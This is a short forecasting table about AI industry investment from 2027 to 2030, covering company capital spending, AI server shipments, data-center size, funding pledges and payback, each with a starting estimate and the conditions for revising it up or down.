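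| Forecast | Starting point in December 2026 | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the nine companies in 2027 | $1.5 trillion | The companies' new budgets imply more than 60% growth | They cut budgets because of weak demand, not late deliveries |
| AI servers shipped in 2027 | About 36% more than in 2026 | Memory prices fall and budgets hold | Memory takes a larger share of the same budgets |
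| Capex in 2030 | $1–4 trillion | AI revenue more than doubles in 2027 and lenders keep their terms | OpenAI's revenue stays flat, Anthropic's growth slows further, or borrowing costs jump |
| Largest single site in 2030 | 4–9 gigawatts | A site gets its power supply early | More states or towns refuse permits |
| A new multi-year pledge | Half the sum, and later than promised | The payer signs a contract without exit clauses, or chips arrive on site | A partner leaves, or the money still depends on other investors |
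| Technical success | The result of a smaller version | Cheap trials predict the results of larger ones | The aim needs a discovery, or tests measure something customers do not want |
| Payback | The share of costs that customers cover | Customers pay from their own income and rental prices hold | Suppliers finance more of the sales, or old chips lose value faster |
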